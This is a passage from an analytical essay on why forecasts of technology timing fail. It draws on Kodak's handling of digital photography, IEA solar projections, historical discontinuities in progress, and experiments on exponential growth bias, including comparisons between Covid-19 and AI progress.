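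Sasson was surprised by how quickly cameras improved. From about 1997, he says, sensors gained roughly a million pixels a year. This growth is linear, but it is faster than doubling every two years while a camera has fewer than about 2.4 million pixels. Cameras therefore improved faster than he had forecast as they approached and passed the threshold he had chosen.

### What Kodak's managers knew

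Some evidence supports the popular story that Kodak was in denial about digital photography. *How Kodak Failed* quotes Sasson's summary of the first reaction to his camera: "that's cute—but don't tell anyone about it". In 1989 the board chose Kay Whitmore, who had spent three decades in the film business, as chief executive over Phil Samper, who understood digital technology. In 1996 Kodak introduced a version of Advantix that let users preview their shots digitally but still recorded them on film. Mui says Kodak spent more than $500 million developing and launching the system and wrote off nearly all the development cost.

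But in the same article, Mui reports that management learned of the threat from Barabba's study in 1981. He describes a company that had a good forecast and did too little with it. He also calls this an inability to see digital photography as disruptive, which confuses failing to foresee a threat with failing to act on it.

Shih goes further in defending Kodak's leaders. He says they were acutely aware of what was coming and constantly tracked how fast digital photography was replacing film. He isn't a neutral witness, since he became one of those leaders when he joined from Silicon Valley in mid-1997. But Vinokurova and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from company speeches, annual reports, internal documents and interviews with 27 former decision-makers. In their January 2022 draft, they report that Kodak spent a third of its research budget on digital technology from the early 1980s.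 They also found that in the mid-1990s Fisher and his finance chief tried to sell the whole company and held talks with Xerox, Intel and Hewlett-Packard, among others. The two men would have had much less reason to look for a buyer if they had believed that film was safe.

Some former employees disagree with Shih. Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital imaging, replied in the comments on the MIT Sloan Management Review article. He writes that by 1993 engineers could easily project when digital imaging would be cheap and good enough for an online photo service, but Kodak wanted digital products to grow only where they would not take sales from film.

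Waybright left in the year Shih arrived, so both could be right about their own time. Shih limits his claim to top management in the years he was there, and accepts that many mid-level managers talked differently. There is also evidence that reluctance and investment went together. In the late 1970s, Sasson's supervisor asked the head of their division whether work on the camera should continue, and he answered, "Yes, and I hope you will fail."

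It is fairly well established that senior managers knew about the threat by 1981. The dispute is about how much they changed their plans in response.

Film's continuing success made its decline harder to anticipate. Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor use the term *illusion of resilience* for a period in which an old technology thrives because the new one is late. Vinokurova and Kapoor apply it to Kodak in the 1990s. Film was growing and highly profitable, and market analysts forecast demand for years to come, while the digital business lost money almost whatever Kodak tried. A manager who went by results would have moved money back into film. But film sold well in those years partly because digital cameras had poor batteries and photo printers were slow, so its sales were little help in predicting how it would do once those problems were solved.

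This explains the hesitation better than denial does, because it applies even to managers who believed the forecasts. But it is much less useful as a warning sign. If cheap cameras or good home printers had taken another twenty years, film would have stayed resilient for that long too, and its sales in 1995 would have looked the same. To tell the two cases apart, Kodak would have had to study the obstacles to digital photography and how fast they were shrinking. Barabba's 1981 study was a start, since it covered displays and printers as well as cameras.

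### Printing and phones

Kodak did better in digital cameras than its reputation suggests. In 2004 and 2005, it sold more of them in the United States than any other company. But the cameras earned little, and Kodak's digital photography business first broke even in 2003. Shih points out that any good engineer could buy the components and build a camera, whereas only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert had been able to compete seriously with Kodak in colour film.

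Kodak had always made its money on film and paper rather than cameras, and it looked for a digital equivalent in printing. DiCamillo said in 1997 that Polaroid, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard would all be "in deep trouble" without printed pictures. In 2000 analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers expected people to print many of their digital photographs at home, and urged Kodak to own inkjet technology because ink was one of the few products with profit margins like those of film.

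In 2005 Kodak appointed Antonio Perez, a former Hewlett-Packard executive, as chief executive, and in 2007 it launched a line of inkjet printers for consumers. Apple introduced the iPhone that year. As smartphones gained better cameras and larger screens, most people no longer needed a separate camera, and they could share pictures without printing them. People took far more photographs, as the industry had expected, but printing still declined. Kodak ran short of cash as it tried to pay for both the printer business and the closure of its film factories.

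Shih concedes that management did not fully recognise what digital photography would do to printing. Even Waybright's proposed online service centred on a facility that would print customers' pictures and deliver them the next day. Sasson had come closer in the 1970s, when he conceived of photography that consumed no film or paper. However, he imagined people viewing the pictures on a television, and he compared the future camera to a pocket calculator with a lens.

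Craig McGowan, a product manager in Shih's division, calls smartphones and social networks a second wave of disruption and thinks this wave harmed Kodak more than the first. Photography, once a business of its own, became a feature of other products. He doubts that Kodak could have beaten Apple at phones or Facebook at social networks, even if it had invented them first.

A forecast of when a technology will succeed doesn't show how long its success will last. The digital camera took 27 years to overtake film, and the iPhone arrived only five years later. Vinokurova and Kapoor compare this with the fax machine, which was first patented in 1843 and became popular in the 1980s. Its mass market was already shrinking in the late 1990s.

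### Which kind of failure it was

Kodak's managers knew by 1981 that photography was moving away from film, and the 1978 forecasts had the right decade. They were wrong about the timing within that decade or so. They first expected consumers to switch sooner than they did, and later expected film to decline more slowly than it did. Whether they also ignored sound warnings depends on the period. Waybright's account suggests that they did before 1997, at least where digital products threatened film, but the research spending and the attempts to sell the company show that they did not simply dismiss the threat.

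However, the people who most needed a warning about the loss of printing and of separate cameras do not seem to have had one. Kodak, Polaroid and the Lehman Brothers analysts all expected printing to remain profitable after photography went digital, and Kodak invested in printers on that basis.

A better forecast of film's decline would have let Kodak close factories sooner and rely less on a shrinking business, but it would not have made digital cameras as profitable as film. Shih thinks that Kodak might have done better by using its skill in chemistry and coating to make other materials, as Fujifilm did, but this would have meant leaving consumer photography while it still earned billions of dollars.

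## Other technologies that fit the pattern, and those that do not

Digital photography took off after a slow phase, which is why people tell its story, but one case can't show how often slow phases end that way. In a made-up example, 100 technologies disappoint for ten years, and ten of them then change an industry. A writer who looks only at the changed industries finds that all ten technologies disappointed at first, and may conclude that early disappointment is a good sign. But only 10 percent of the technologies that disappointed went on to succeed, and the writer can't know this without also counting the 90 that failed.

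### Solar power

Forecasts of solar power were too low for many years. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects in its annual outlook how much solar capacity the world will install. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared these projections with actual installations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes his conclusion that the IEA had assumed in every outlook since 2002 that the industry would hardly grow or even shrink.

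In early 2016, the IEA expected the world to add 50 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity a year, with growth levelling off in 2017 (ScienceAlert). In its 2018 baseline, yearly additions fell steadily to 90 GW by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The world added 605 GW in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026), nearly seven times the baseline's figure for 2035. Solar panels produced over 8 percent of the world's electricity that year, more than twice as much electricity as they produced in 2022.

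*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA repeated the error each year. The agency raised its starting point to match the latest figures, but still projected almost flat yearly additions, so total capacity would grow in a nearly straight line. This is the linear extrapolation of premise 3, made by professionals who had the data. In the agency's defence, its baseline was a scenario built on governments' declared policies, so it comes out too low whenever governments go on to do more.

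In May 2021, the IEA raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25 percent over the figures it had published six months earlier (Evans 2021, *‘Exceptional new normal’*). In 2024 it expected the world to add 5,500 GW of renewable capacity by 2030, but a year later it cut this forecast to 4,600 GW. RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts* attributes the cut mainly to regulatory changes in the United States, including an early end to federal tax incentives.

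The agency also expected solar installations to slow slightly between 2026 and 2028, according to pv magazine USA's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). But Infobae's *La capacidad de renovables subirá un 57 % entre 2026-2031* (2026) reports that Chinese solar installations in the first nine months of 2026 were 55 percent lower than a year earlier, after China replaced fixed tariffs with compulsory auctions. The IEA expects worldwide additions of all renewables to fall by 11 percent in 2026, which would end a run of 21 record years. Part of the fall is due to timing, since China installed nearly 370 GW in 2025, and PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* notes that developers had hurried to finish projects before the rules changed.

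The IEA now expects 3,600 GW of new solar capacity from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). That is 600 GW a year, about the same as in 2025, so the IEA is again forecasting flat annual installations. It could be right this time. The agency also estimates that more than 90 percent of Chinese solar component manufacturers are losing money in a price war. Some of the recent fall in panel prices may come from selling at a loss rather than from cheaper production, and manufacturers can't sell at a loss indefinitely.

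Solar power supports premise 3 better than it supports premise 2. Installations grew for two decades, but solar did not become good enough everywhere at once, because sunshine, electricity prices and subsidies differ from country to country. Forecasters were surprised by a small amount each year.

### Smartphones, video calls and virtual reality

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that forecasts are often right about what will come but much less often about when. The essay's main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab, whose researchers were trying to invent the future of computing. Gwern finds that many of their expectations describe ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s. But few of the people in the book became rich from being right, because they started a few years too early or too late.

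People expected smartphones long before they became popular. People at the Media Lab saw how useful a pocket-sized computer would be, and in 1989 General Magic envisioned similar small, networked devices with touchscreens. For years afterwards, people used mobile phones almost entirely for voice calls. Gwern quotes a 2013 interview with an industry observer who had expected smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and was "disappointed over and over again" before sales suddenly soared. Apple and Google, which entered the market late, had most of the success.

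The videophone may have failed at first because it wasn't yet good enough for people to use, rather than because they didn't want video calls. It appeared at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and did not catch on. People later cited it as proof that engineers didn't understand their customers, on the grounds that nobody would want to put on make-up before making a call. In 2012 Gwern watched an aunt use an iPhone for a video call with her daughter half a continent away, and concluded that the early videophones had simply been too poor.

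Virtual reality (VR) took even longer. According to Gwern, people clearly foresaw it in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and displays were adequate. Jaron Lanier, one of its pioneers, blames the delay on the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. No VR project could have brought these costs down by itself, but manufacturers did so by making billions of smartphones.

By then few people were still following virtual reality. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says someone could have built its Rift headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, and a year later for about $500. Facebook bought Oculus in 2014 for $2.3 billion. Luckey's account fits premise 5, since decades of failure had probably discouraged people from checking whether the parts had become cheap enough.

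Headsets still aren't everyday devices like smartphones. They may need to be lighter and more comfortable, in which case the threshold is higher than Luckey thought, or most people may not want them. We can't tell which from poor sales, because a product sells badly both when it isn't good enough yet and when nobody wants it. Videophones also sold badly, and sceptics wrongly concluded that people didn't want them.

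Forecasters can misjudge a threshold by an enormous factor. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1970 that his colleagues mostly agreed hardware was not the chief obstacle to human-level AI. Gwern estimates that the computing power available then was too low by a factor of at least a million. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, or 40 years if computing power doubles every two years.

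Even a correct forecast may not help an investor much. Pets.com sold pet supplies online in the 1990s and its shares became worthless, but Chewy, which does much the same thing, was worth $30 billion in mid-2021. There were 272 car companies in 1909. Three eventually dominated the industry, and two of those later went bankrupt. Gwern therefore suggests that investors revisit a failed but attractive idea at growing intervals, for example after 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 years.

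Gwern warns about survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. People remember successful companies and forget the ones that failed, so success looks inevitable in hindsight. Google, for example, was one of many search engines and took four years to find a profitable business model.

The warning also applies to the essay's main claim, because most of its examples are ideas that eventually worked. They are good evidence that people with the right idea often get the date wrong, but not that forecasters usually have the right idea. Testing that would require counting the predictions in Brand's book that never came true. Even then, a prediction without a date is hard to count as false. The videophone, for example, looked like a failed prediction for more than forty years before it caught on.

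### Growth that stopped

The record for the fastest aircraft rose for about seventy years and then stopped rising. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical trends, includes these records from 1903 to 1976. The record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, broke it. After that it rose by 129 miles per hour a year. Extending this later rate from 1976 to 2026 would have produced a forecast of nearly 8,700 miles per hour, about four times the actual record.

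According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, aircraft engines went through three or four generations, each improving until it reached its limits. Better engines replaced the earlier generations, but the speed record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour because the last generation had reached its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. In aviation, the successors that Kurzweil counts on arrived several times and then stopped coming.

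The steamship *Great Eastern* is a more extreme example of missing demand. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes it as about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there were never enough of them. Its owners never filled the cargo holds and sold the ship in 1864 after years of losses. By many measures, no one built a larger ship for forty years. British warships had also been growing at an accelerating pace, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s.

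A technology can regain momentum after a long stall. Nuclear power grew slowly for decades in most rich countries, but the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports renewed momentum in several regions, with construction starting on more than 12 GW of reactors in 2025. That is small next to the 605 GW of solar capacity installed that year, even after accounting for reactors producing several times as much electricity per gigawatt.

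### How often progress jumps

AI Impacts asked more systematically how often technological progress jumps far ahead of its earlier trend. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions from a public bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and other sources, including image searches for graphs with abrupt changes. They then looked for measures with usable historical data and found 38 trends in 21 areas. Because they were deliberately looking for jumps, they describe the sample as "heavily skewed" towards such jumps.

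They measured each jump, which they call a discontinuity, in years of earlier progress. Suppose that a quantity has been growing by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress, in five years. The discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend with doubling time T, the size of the discontinuity is

D = T · log₂(x₁ / x₀) − Δt,

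where x₀ is the last value, x₁ is the new one and Δt is the time between them.

The researchers found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, 39 of which were at least a hundred. Many of these came from trends so noisy or sparse that a surprising value meant little. Ten events produced a discontinuity of at least a hundred years that the researchers judged to be a clear break with an established trend.

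| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by an object | 227 |
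| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

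We can learn little from this list about fast exponential technologies, because the measure makes large discontinuities nearly impossible for them. If performance doubles every two years, a hundred-year jump would require 50 doublings at once, an improvement of about a million billion times. Even a ten-year jump would require a 32-fold improvement. Nuclear weapons could jump thousands of years ahead partly because conventional explosives had become only about four times as powerful in the previous thousand years.

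Premise 2 doesn't require such jumps, and some famous inventions caused none in the study's data. For example, the researchers found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, or in computer chess between 1984 and 2018.

Transatlantic flight fits premise 2 closely. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster every few years, but this had no effect on the Atlantic crossing record because none could fly the 1,600 miles nonstop. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner.

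The jump in speed in 1957 was even harder to avoid, because an intercontinental missile is unpowered for most of its flight and must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first missile that could do so would therefore be much faster than any aircraft of the time. Grace thinks someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted this. This case is an exception to premise 4, because the forecaster could calculate the threshold instead of guessing what customers would accept.

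The study also found a problem with premise 1. Grace found that the rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest temperature of superconduction, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who had extrapolated the earlier rate would have greatly underestimated later progress. Grace calls the link a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a discontinuity is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

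### How new technologies start

Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the same project, noticed four patterns among the major advances it covered. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (2022), he proposes that the first version of a technology is nearly always very poor, that the technology then improves quickly, that rapid progress usually precedes the first version, and that experts disagree about what will work until somebody succeeds.

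The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed for good within about a month. The first aeroplane to fly nonstop across the Atlantic crash-landed in Ireland. Korzekwa thinks first versions perform poorly because inventors who want to reach a milestone concentrate on the one or two features they need and neglect the rest. The 1919 transatlantic crew, for example, flew a bomber that had been modified for range and did not need to carry bombs. Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, because the Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly from very scarce materials.

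Improvement afterwards can be much faster than before. From 1800 to 1945, the brightest artificial light doubled in intensity about every ten years. After the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than 15 years. A forecaster in 1959 relying on the old doubling time would have expected about one and a half doublings by 1975, but there were about thirty. Korzekwa acknowledges exceptions to this pattern. Computer hardware kept improving at much the same rate when its underlying technology changed.

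More progress also happens before a major advance than is apparent in hindsight. Lamps had been improving quickly since the 1930s, and in the early 1940s researchers produced very intense flashes of light by setting off explosives in argon gas. Korzekwa was often surprised to find that lesser-known advances like these made a famous invention look like a much smaller jump. He concedes that technology in general was speeding up for most of this time, which could explain the whole pattern.

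Experts often disagreed even shortly before a technology succeeded. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work, and some scientists on the Manhattan Project thought the bomb would fail entirely. Scepticism and misunderstanding about penicillin delayed its development by about ten years. Disagreement among experts is therefore weak evidence that an advance is far away.

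However, a poor prototype and a divided field are not evidence that the advance is close. Korzekwa studied technologies that worked. Experts presumably also disagreed about many that didn't, and the first versions of those were probably just as bad. Korzekwa puts the chance that at least one of his four patterns is mostly wrong at about 50 percent.

### What base rate the cases support

Before they consider the details of one case, forecasters start with a base rate, which is how often something happens in a group of similar cases. In the AI Impacts study, 32 percent of the trends contained at least one clear jump of a hundred years or more. The average rate was about one such jump per trend per thousand years, which gives a trend roughly a 3 percent chance of one over any thirty years.

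These figures are probably too high for technology in general because the sample is skewed. AI Impacts may have missed some jumps in trends with short records, but it still treats its result as a loose upper bound. The rate also varies greatly with the type of measure. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities of ten years or more per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures.

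Neither figure is the base rate at which disappointing technologies take off. The AI Impacts figures count leaps in capability, including several that changed very little. Few people needed the *Great Eastern*, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The figures also leave out technologies, such as digital cameras, that improved smoothly and then changed an industry.

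To estimate reliably how often a slow phase ends in a takeoff, researchers would have to start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every technology that a trade magazine called promising in 1990. They would then record which technologies took off, which stalled and how long each took. Gwern, AI Impacts and Korzekwa did not work from such a list, so their cases do not provide a reliable estimate.

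## Why people underestimate exponential growth

Even when a technology does keep improving exponentially, people tend to expect too little of it. Researchers call the tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become *exponential growth bias*. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes this bias with two functions. The true value after t periods is f(t) = x₀(1 + r)^t, where x₀ is the starting value and r is the growth rate, and the value a person expects is b(t). The person's beliefs are accurate if b(t) equals f(t) at every date, and biased if b(t) is too low.

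The usual explanation is that people treat exponential growth as linear. If $100 earns 10 percent a year, compound interest turns it into $1,745 after 30 years, but a linear estimate that adds $10 every year gives only $400. According to premise 3, people make a similar mistake about technology.

### Extending a series of numbers

In the best-known experiment, *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for the value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and continuing at that rate gives 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 percent of participants gave less than half this figure, and two thirds gave less than a tenth.

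*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) gives a formula for these underestimates. If a series really grows by a factor of e^b per period, people extend it as if the factor were α · e^(βb), where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In the 1975 series, b is 1, so the true growth rate is 172 percent a year. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, a person would assume 22 percent a year and predict that the series would rise from 148 to about 400 in five years. Showing people more of the series didn't improve their answers, so a longer record of steady progress may not correct their intuition.

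People extrapolate exponential change considerably better when the numbers fall than when they rise. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that about a quarter of participants extended falling number series correctly. Much technical progress can be stated either way, for example as more computation per dollar or fewer dollars per computation. However, a falling series can't go below zero, which leaves less room for a large error.

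The psychologist Gregory Jones (1984) objects in *Perception of inflation* that 22,026 wasn't the correct answer, because the experimenters hadn't told participants that the growth was exponential and other curves also fit the five numbers. A participant who expected growth to slow was making a different assumption, not an arithmetic error.

In a 1983 experiment, Gideon Keren told Canadian participants that an item had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that this 70 percent annual inflation would continue. He then asked for the price 13 years later. The correct answer is $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70.

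At 70 percent a year, a price doubles about every 1.3 years, or about ten times in 13 years. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, recommends remembering that ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000, which makes it easy to estimate that $3.00 would grow to about $3,000. The typical participant seems instead to have taken the most recent increase, $1.24, and added it 13 times to $3.00. That gives $19.12, which is very close to the median answer and consistent with Kurzweil's "intuitive linear view".

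Jones thinks people follow a quadratic curve, whose yearly increases grow by a constant amount. The curve gives $55.40 in this example, and he argues that participants estimated it imperfectly. Keren also tested Israelis, who had recently lived through high inflation. Their answers were above the quadratic curve but below the exponential one, so experience may reduce the bias without removing it.

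Keren's reply, *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model* (1984), maintains that the underestimation of exponential growth is well documented and that only the mental process behind it is unclear. His own experiment supports him, because its participants knew the growth rate. The 1975 experiment is much weaker evidence. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls it "seriously flawed" and notes that researchers cite it more and more.

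### Loans and savings

*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) looked for the bias outside the laboratory, using surveys from the 1970s and 1980s. The surveys asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. Someone who answers $1,200 might say the rate is 20 percent, but it is about 35 percent a year, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month.

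Households with a larger exponential-growth bias borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar households. *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2015) reports that these households also had lower net worth. These are correlations, and people who misjudge interest rates may differ from others in ways the surveys didn't record. The question used to measure this bias also tests whether people understand instalment loans, a different skill from predicting growth.

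Households with a stronger exponential growth bias used financial advice more and benefited more from it. But people in general are poor judges of when they need help. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that how much participants would pay for help with the arithmetic of exponential growth tasks had little to do with how much it helped them.

### Covid-19 and instruction

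*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments run with American participants in the second half of March 2020, when US Covid-19 cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants estimated the total number of cases on each of the past five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. The bias therefore affects how people judge past growth as well as how they predict future growth.

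In the second experiment, the researchers briefly explained to a randomly chosen group that many people wrongly imagine a constant daily increase, and that cases were in fact doubling every three days. This group's guesses were closer to the real curve than the other participants' guesses, but still too low.

In the third experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days ahead. One group first wrote down estimates for every third day. Their final estimates were 173 percent higher than those of people who answered in one step. Each step was exactly one doubling, so this group only had to double the previous number each time. This shows that people can do the calculation when somebody divides it up for them, but they may not divide it up themselves.

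In both experiments, the instructed group also supported social distancing more. The statistical evidence for this is moderate, since chance alone would produce differences that large about 2 percent of the time. A German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (2021), also found that a brief lesson reduced the bias and raised support for distancing.

Higher estimates of exponential growth aren't always more accurate. Cases that double every three days multiply by 32 in 15 days. The United States had about 200,000 confirmed COVID-19 cases at the end of March 2020, so another 15 days at that pace would have produced 6.4 million cases by the middle of April. The actual count was well under a million because growth had slowed.

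Lammers and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the bias persisted among people with mathematical training and when researchers paid participants for correct answers. They also cite evidence that the people who think most consistently in linear terms are especially confident in their forecasts. If the same is true of technology forecasts, people with the strongest bias will be the least likely to check their intuition.

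### What logarithmic charts show and hide

Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so it is easy to estimate when a new technology will match a competing one by extending the line to the competitor's level. If growth slows, the line flattens and the estimate will be too early.

On a logarithmic scale, every doubling looks the same size, so a reader who ignores the numbers on the axis won't notice how much more later doublings add.

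In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (2022), Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene asked 521 people to extend the trend in scatterplots. People extended linear trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy. A logarithmic scale and knowledge of mathematics both reduced the error. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) reports an experiment with 122 participants during the COVID-19 pandemic. The underestimates were largest when participants saw an epidemic at an advanced stage on a chart with an ordinary linear scale. Some predictions from logarithmic charts were close to the correct value.

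*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy et al., 2023) tested how well people read charts and predict growth from them. With an ordinary chart, participants answered about 90 percent of questions about its contents correctly, but about 40 percent chose the wrong answer when comparing the future growth of several curves. Participants with a logarithmic chart predicted better but often misread values because they assumed the small marks on the axis were evenly spaced. Participants' estimates of future growth were too low with the ordinary chart and too high with the logarithmic one.

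The researchers also compared people trained in the humanities with people trained in formal sciences such as mathematics. The two groups did equally well at first, but the formal science group learned more from a short lesson on the charts. So mathematical training doesn't reliably protect people from the bias, though it may make the bias easier to correct.

### Covid-19 and commentary on AI

In his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, compares the public discussion of AI with the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. He recalls that politicians and journalists treated a global pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in cases had made its scale clear. In his view, commentators now make a similar mistake with AI when they see a model make programming errors and conclude that AI will never program well,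 or notice little difference between two successive models and conclude that progress has stopped. He points instead to measured trends, including the growing length of tasks that models can complete.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. They offer this as a plausible extension of research on exponential growth bias and don't test it on people's beliefs about AI.

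Comparing AI to the early spread of COVID-19 is a good argument against using the current state of either to predict its future. The low number of cases in February 2020 was poor evidence about April, and the mistakes AI models make now are poor evidence about what models will do in three years. The comparison is a weaker reason to expect growth in AI capabilities to continue.

An epidemic grows exponentially because each infected person infects others, which keeps new infections proportional to existing ones until immunity or changes in behaviour slow the spread. AI progress has no equally simple mechanism. Its trends are patterns in past data, and they depend partly on companies continuing to spend more on computing and research.

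An epidemic can also be measured by counting infections. Official case counts were imperfect because they depended on how many people were tested, but twice as many infections meant roughly twice as many patients. Hospitals knew how many beds they had, so they could calculate how many infections would fill them. The population also set a known limit on growth. If cases had kept doubling every three days from 200,000, the virus would have infected all 330 million Americans in about 32 days, so growth had to slow within weeks.

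Measures of AI are harder to translate into effects. O'Neill and colleagues take a doubling of task length every seven months to mean that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The arithmetic is right, since six years contain just over ten doublings. But a model that can do tasks 1,000 times as long won't necessarily replace 1,000 times as many workers or be worth 1,000 times as much to a firm. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may not apply to real-world tasks.

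The pace of each trend also affects how soon people learn they were wrong about it. Five doublings took 15 days at the pandemic's early rate, but they take almost three years with a doubling time of seven months. Someone who dismissed the virus in early March had to reconsider by the end of the month, but someone who dismisses AI can go years without being clearly proven wrong.

Covid-19 is also an example chosen with hindsight. The SARS outbreak of 2003 grew quickly too, but health authorities contained it after about 8,000 known cases, and people who expected it to pass were right.

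Someone who says that AI progress is about to stop may be making the same mistake as Keren's participants, or may have a reason to expect a ceiling. Kucharski suggests that people write down what they expect and later compare it with what happened, which he thinks would have improved the debate about Covid-19. Commentators on AI could help readers tell a mistake from a reasoned forecast by writing down the performance they expect in each of the next three years and the reason for any slowdown.

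### Errors with other causes

Participants in these experiments knew that the quantity they were estimating was growing. Premise 3 concerns people who judge a technology by its present usefulness, which hardly grows during the slow phase. Someone who tried a digital camera in 1987, 1991 and 1995, and each time found it worse and far more expensive than a film camera, would have seen no growth to extrapolate. Being able to calculate exponential growth perfectly wouldn't have helped, because the person, like Kurzweil's lake owner, was watching the wrong quantity.

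Premise 3 therefore doesn't depend on exponential growth bias. The experiments also indicate that many people would still guess too low if they looked at the right numbers. For technology, though, a guess below the exponential can be sensible. Schonger and Sele list the adoption of new technologies among exponential processes, but they note that most or all such processes have a limit and that an S-curve may describe them better in the long run.

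The bias also does not explain the mistakes of people who knew the growth rate, such as Sasson and the Kodak managers who had forecasts of the change. They were unsure of the threshold, and calculating the growth more accurately would not have identified it.

Finally, the bias makes forecasts too low, so it can't explain forecasts that were too high, such as Kodak's expectations for its digital business in the 1990s or many early promises about AI. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) collected Covid-19 hospital forecasts that also proved far too high. In mid-March, a Harvard analysis projected that at least 1.2 million adults in California would need hospital treatment, and the governor said the state needed 50,000 more beds. By mid-April, Covid-19 patients occupied less than 20% of the state's intensive care beds. California had ordered residents to stay at home by then, so part of the difference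 may be because people acted on the warning.

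## Why early data do not reveal the date or the ceiling

A forecaster who handles exponential growth correctly still has to know how long the growth will last and how good the technology must become to meet users' needs. Measurements from the slow phase contain little information about how long growth will last and none about what users need, because they record only what the technology can do. This is premise 4, and it also limits how much support steady growth in the past can give premise 1.

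### An S-curve before it bends

The logistic curve from the first section is

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

with its ceiling at K and its midpoint at t₀. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is very close to the exponential

y(t) = K · e^(r(t − t₀)).

Dividing the first formula by the second gives x/y = 1 − x/K. The S-curve therefore falls short of the exponential by the fraction x/K, which is the share of the ceiling it has reached.

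| Doubling times before the midpoint | Share of the ceiling reached (equal to the shortfall) |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 0 | 50% |

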